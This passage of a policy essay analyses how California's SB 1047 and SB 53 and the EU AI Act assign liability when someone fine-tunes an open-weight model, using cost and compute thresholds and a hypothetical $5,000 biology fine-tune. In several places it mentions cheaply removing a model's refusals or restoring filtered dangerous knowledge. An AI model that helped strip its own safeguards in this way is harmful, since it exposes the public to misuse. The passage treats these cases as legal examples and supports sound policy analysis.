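The committee recorded opposition from a coalition of industry associations and from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that the bill would hold original developers liable for misuse they couldn't fully predict. Developers couldn't meet some of the March requirements for published weights, because they can't shut down copies on other people's computers. The March version required a developer to be able to shut its model down, and it excused an honest mistake about safety only if the developer reported it within 30 days and stopped operating the model.

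The California Legislature passed a much-changed version, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), at the end of August. Its shutdown requirement now applied only to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. The bill also divided responsibility between the original developer and whoever modified the model.

To be covered, a model now had to cost more than $100 million in computing as well as take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. That person owed the same duties as any other developer, including a written safety protocol, testing before release and yearly audits. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* stresses that people who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning owed nothing under the bill. Calvin worked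 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's co-sponsors, and presents the $10 million floor as protection for open-source developers.

The original developer's safety protocol still had to describe how its tests assessed the risks of fine-tuning and other changes. The developer also had to take reasonable care to stop the model and its derivatives from causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm, the bill's term for disasters like those in the March text. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of such a harm.

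SB 1047's definition of a derivative seems to have contained a drafting error. It included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, so on a literal reading a model modified for $200 was not a derivative. The definition therefore appeared to leave out the cheap modifications that worry people most about open weights, though a court might still have found that the original model "materially enabled" whatever the $200 version did.

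### What "materially enabled" would have meant

The August text covered only harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled. In Calvin's example, a bad actor modifies a safe model to make it highly dangerous. The original developer would be liable only if access to its model had made a real difference, so it would not be liable if the bad actor could just as easily have made a dangerous model from scratch.

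Hardly anyone can train such a model from scratch, because it costs over $100 million. If that is the alternative, nearly every harmful modification of a covered model would count as materially enabled. The answer could be different if the bad actor could have downloaded another company's model and modified it for the same price. The exclusion did not specify which alternative to consider, so a court would have had to choose. Evaluators face the same problem when they estimate marginal risk, but the court would have faced it after the harm had occurred.

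Another exclusion covered information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a covered model or a derivative of one. Calvin explains that the legislature added the words "ordinary person" so that the exclusion would not remove liability for a model that combined obscure virology papers as an expert would. To apply this exclusion, a court would need to know what ordinary people can find and understand without the model. The 2023 experiment with Llama 2 could not have shown this because it had no internet-only group.

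Neither exclusion depended on whether an ability was latent in the released model. The developer would not have been liable for a latent ability that gave users nothing beyond what a search engine could, but could have been liable for an ability that someone else added if the developer's model made adding it practical.

SB 1047 would not have covered most of the models used in experiments on whether fine-tuning reveals or confers abilities, because they were too small. The computing used to train gpt-oss-120b, for example, cost an estimated $4.2 million, far below the bill's $100 million minimum.

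### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on size and cost, which could reassure the public while missing smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, also by Wiener. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations despite the earlier objection. It also kept protection for whistleblowers, a duty to report serious safety incidents, and versions of the exclusions for public information and for harms to which a model did not materially contribute. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It dropped the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, the shutdown requirement, the yearly audits and the separate threshold for fine-tuners.

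Under SB 53, a developer's own fine-tuning counts toward the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that defines a frontier model. Someone who makes a small change to another company's model does not become a frontier developer, because they would have to use that much computing themselves. The original developer must publish its approach to risk and follow it, but SB 53 does not set a standard for how extensively the developer must test what others could add to the model.

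Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that tort law, which lets people sue for harm caused by carelessness, applies to software unless a statute provides otherwise. A victim in California could therefore still sue the original developer of a modified model today, though it is hard to predict how a court would treat the modification.

Some campaigners want to return to a test of what a model can do after fine-tuning. A template state bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with extreme AI risks, assesses a model by what it can do, "whether through initial design or subsequent fine-tuning". Like the March text of SB 1047, the bill makes a capability's origin irrelevant. The quoted clause also sets no limit on how much fine-tuning counts.

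### The European one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", roughly the person or company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. Providers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation unless the model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft.

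The EU AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream modifier, meaning someone who changes another company's model, becomes a provider only if the change is significant for the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model.

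A modifier who exceeds this threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on the additional duties for such models. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

For a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. An H100 chip running at 40% of peak speed performs roughly 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so reaching the threshold takes about 2.3 million GPU-hours, or $4.6 million at $2 an hour. An adversary with a seven-figure budget, like the one OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, could spend $4 million modifying such a model and stay below the threshold.

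The Commission first considered a threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ operations for every model, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. That is about a thousandth of the final figure for this example, and that much computing would cost less than $5,000. The Commission explains that it made the final threshold relative because the same training data takes more computing on a larger model. A fixed threshold would treat a company that trained a large model more strictly than one that trained a small model on the same data.

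If a modifier doesn't know how much computing the original model took and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. This can make the threshold much lower. For example, if a model without systemic risk took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, a modifier who knows that figure can use 3 × 10²⁴ without becoming a provider, while one who can't know or estimate it becomes a provider at 3.3 × 10²², about a ninetieth as much.

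### Below the line

Conferring an ability can take far less than a third of the original training compute. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing biology knowledge in their filtered models with about 1/1,800 of the amount of text used in pretraining. Compute for a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so reaching a third would have taken about 600 times as much text as they used. Kuulmets and colleagues taught Llama 2 most of its Estonian with at most 0.25% of the amount of text Meta had used to train it.

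The European Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications might so far meet the criterion. Its *General FAQ* presents this as an advantage, because most companies can build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, finds that neither the EU AI Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who must ensure that a smaller modification complies. Orrick reads them as implying that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make. The Commission's reasoning about foreseeability also suggests this. If large modifiers have duties because nobody could have foreseen what they would do, the original provider should presumably be able to foresee more of what small modifiers do.

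That may be too much to ask of providers. Before the Commission published the guidelines, its research centre commissioned a study of when a modified model should count as new. The study, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), examined whether a provider could calculate in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour. The researchers knew of no technique for this and doubted that anyone would develop one soon. A provider can still fine-tune the model itself and measure the result, as OpenAI did, but such tests cover only the data and methods it tries.

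Pacchiardi and colleagues found no objective point at which a modified model becomes a different one. They suggested either measuring the change in behaviour directly or using a proxy such as computing power, cost or the amount of data. Before relying on a proxy, researchers would need to fine-tune several models by varying amounts and measure how much their abilities changed. They would set a threshold only if the proxy predicted the change well.

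Even direct measurement could miss a dangerous modification. Pacchiardi and colleagues preferred to compare broad profiles of ability because the EU AI Act focuses on general-purpose models. They acknowledge that this method would not count a model as new if it improved at only a few specific tasks. One of those tasks might be troubleshooting work on a dangerous virus. Their alternative method compares answers to individual questions and can focus on a particular subject, but someone has to choose that subject in advance.

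### Enforcement in 2026

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still described them as current guidance on 30 July 2026. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

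Under the EU AI Act, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days too late to qualify. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and expects to use its formal powers when those prove insufficient. Companies that publish models under their own names have a reason to cooperate that an anonymous person uploading a modified model lacks.

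### One cheap fine-tune under both sets of rules

Suppose a company publishes a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and about $167 million to train. Someone spends $5,000 fine-tuning it on specialist biological data, which gives it the ability to help novices create a known biological threat, and posts the result online. A stranger downloads the modified model and uses it to kill a large number of people.

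Under the March 2024 text of SB 1047, the company would have had to consider this possibility before release and, if it could not reasonably rule it out, apply the full set of safeguards. Under the August text, the person who did the fine-tuning would have had no duties, because the $5,000 spent on it was far below the $10 million threshold. The company's liability would have depended on whether it had taken reasonable care and whether its release had materially enabled the attack. The maximum civil penalty was 10% of the computing cost of training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or about $17 million and $50 million here. The company could also have owed damages.

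In the EU, the fine-tuner would meet the Commission's criterion only by using more than 4 × 10²⁵ operations. For $5,000 they get about 3.6 × 10²¹, or roughly 1/11,000 of that. But the criterion is only indicative, and a new ability to help novices with a biological threat is surely a significant change in the model's systemic risk, so a regulator could argue that the fine-tuner became a provider anyway. That argument is harder to make because the FAQ describes the one-third threshold as the specific test. If the fine-tuner had kept the model private, they would not have been a provider, because they would not have placed it on the market.

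The original company would remain the provider of a model with systemic risk. It would have to keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout the model's life, but it couldn't change copies people had already downloaded.

The next table compares this case with three other ways to fine-tune the same model. It shows the fine-tuner's position, not the original developer's.

| Fine-tuning | What it does | Danger | SB 1047, August text | EU compute criterion |
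|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 on specialist biological data | Confers a dangerous ability | High | No duties | Not a provider |
| $200 to remove refusals | Reveals a dangerous ability | High | No duties | Not a provider |
| $60 million on languages the model barely knew | Confers harmless abilities | Low | Full duties | Provider |
| $60 million of practice at office work | Mostly makes existing skills reliable | Low | Full duties | Provider |

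Of the modifications in the table, only those that take little computing are dangerous. Of the two at each level of computing, one reveals an ability and the other confers one. The amount of computing therefore doesn't show where an ability came from or how dangerous it is. A company can estimate it before starting work, though, and legislators may reasonably want a rule that lets most small modifiers know they have no obligations. But a rule based on computing is a poor way to identify who made a model dangerous.

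Several people can also modify a model in turn. If four companies each add training worth 10% of the compute used to train the original model, they add 40% in total, but none crosses the EU's threshold alone. It is unclear whether their contributions count together. Calvin explains that under SB 1047, people would have had duties only if they did enough fine-tuning themselves to reach the bill's threshold. Calvin expected courts to stop companies from deliberately splitting the work to stay below it.

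### Liability for reconfiguring a model

Leyi Zhang's *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes making the modifier liable for what the modification does. Zhang argues that the law still treats fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model, although it can change how the model behaves, what risks it poses and where it is suitable. Zhang calls such a change "capability reconfiguration".

Under the proposal, responsibility would follow control over the model's capabilities, and the modifier would owe a duty of care throughout fine-tuning. Data would have separate liability rules. Modifiers would be responsible for any objectively foreseeable expansion of capability, and they would have to disclose risks and keep records.

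In the hypothetical case, the person who spent $5,000 would no longer escape liability just because the sum was small. They controlled the fine-tuning, and anyone who trains a model on specialist biological data can foresee that it may get better at biology. Someone who removed the model's refusals would also be liable, since Zhang's concept includes changes to the boundaries of a model's behaviour. So nobody would have to prove that the ability was new to hold the modifier liable.

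"Objectively foreseeable" presumably means that a careful person would have foreseen the expansion, whether or not the modifier did. That standard is easy to apply to biological data but harder to apply to what Zhang calls "capability spillover", in which fine-tuning for one purpose changes something else. A small company could easily cause such a change without noticing. In Taylor and colleagues' experiments, for example, training on a coding task improved a model's reasoning.

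The duty to keep records would help a court decide what the modifier contributed. If the records showed that the fine-tuning data contained the dangerous knowledge, the modifier would struggle to blame the original developer. If the data contained only examples of polite compliance, the knowledge must have come from elsewhere, probably pretraining.

Zhang thinks the EU is already moving in this direction through its rules on "substantial modification". Those rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and whether a change counts as substantial depends partly on whether it alters the system's intended purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that the concept doesn't transfer directly to general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose. Zhang finds that China's rules on generative AI set out general principles but don't specify how to assign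 responsibility for fine-tuning.

The main limitation of Zhang's rules is that lawsuits deter only people whom a court can find and who have something to lose. The rules would probably make companies more careful about the modified models they publish, but they would do little to deter a terrorist working alone.

### Supplying a danger and enabling one

Many people feel it is worse to supply something dangerous than to supply something that another person makes dangerous. If they are right, a developer should answer for abilities latent in its model but not for those someone else conferred.

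Suppose a company sells two workshop machines. One has a working pistol inside, behind a panel held on by a single screw. The other has no pistol, but any buyer can use it to make one in an hour with a widely sold $20 kit. The company knows both facts, and buyers have no other easy way to get a pistol. It would be hard to condemn selling the first machine but defend selling the second without precautions, because buyers of both end up with a pistol at almost no cost, and the company knows they will.

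A third machine is an ordinary lathe, on which a skilled metalworker could make a pistol in a month. Few people would blame the company for selling it. Neither the lathe nor the second machine comes with a pistol, so that can't explain the difference in blame. The difference is probably that the lathe saves a would-be criminal much less effort and that fewer buyers could make a pistol with it.

The comparison supports the view that developers should take precautions against cheap, foreseeable modification, whether it reveals an ability or confers one. It also explains why they are less obliged to do so when the modification is expensive or when people could easily use something else.

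The venture-capital firm a16z argues, correctly, that existing law already holds people responsible when they use AI to break the law, and that their use of AI is no excuse. But more than one person can be responsible for the same harm, even when one of them chose to commit a crime. Courts often treat a later crime as breaking the link between an earlier careless act and the harm, but generally not when the risk of that crime was what made the act careless. For example, someone who agrees to guard a building and leaves it unlocked can be liable for a burglary.

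The criminal's choice also gives no reason to hold a developer responsible for a model's latent abilities but not for those added by fine-tuning. A person who removes a model's refusals to reach a latent ability chooses to do wrong as freely as one who trains the model on new data to add an ability. If that choice excuses the developer in the second case, it should also excuse the developer in the first.

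Relying on punishing the criminal is also impractical, because a person who causes mass casualties may be dead or impossible to trace, and could never pay for the damage. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that liability after the event is inadequate for the most advanced AI and calls for regulation that checks developers' precautions beforehand.

Whether fine-tuning reveals a capability or confers it still affects what a developer can reasonably foresee. A developer knows or can find out what was in its pretraining text, but it can't know every dataset that other people will collect in the five years after release. A developer that trained a model on virology papers would therefore have more trouble claiming surprise than one that had removed them.

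Origin also affects which precautions are available. The company could remove the hidden pistol without making its machine any less useful, but it might have to redesign the second machine or stop selling it. Similarly, a developer can cheaply filter dangerous biology out of its training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, but has no comparably cheap and reliable way to stop a model from learning something new. We can reasonably expect a developer to filter its data, and blame it for publishing a latent ability that filtering would have removed. A developer that filtered its data has done more of what it could, even if someone then restored the ability for $50. It may still have been wrong to publish the weights if it knew the ability could be restored so cheaply and no comparable model was available.

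Responsibility may have to be shared among the developer, the modifier and the criminal when the modifier meant no harm. Suppose a virology laboratory spends $100,000 teaching a model about dangerous viruses and publishes the weights for other scientists, and a criminal then misuses them. The laboratory knew exactly which knowledge it had added, and it could have shared the model only with people it had checked. The original developer may have known only that some laboratory might do this one day. Both should have taken care, but the laboratory should bear more of the blame than if it had only removed the refusals from a model that already had the knowledge.
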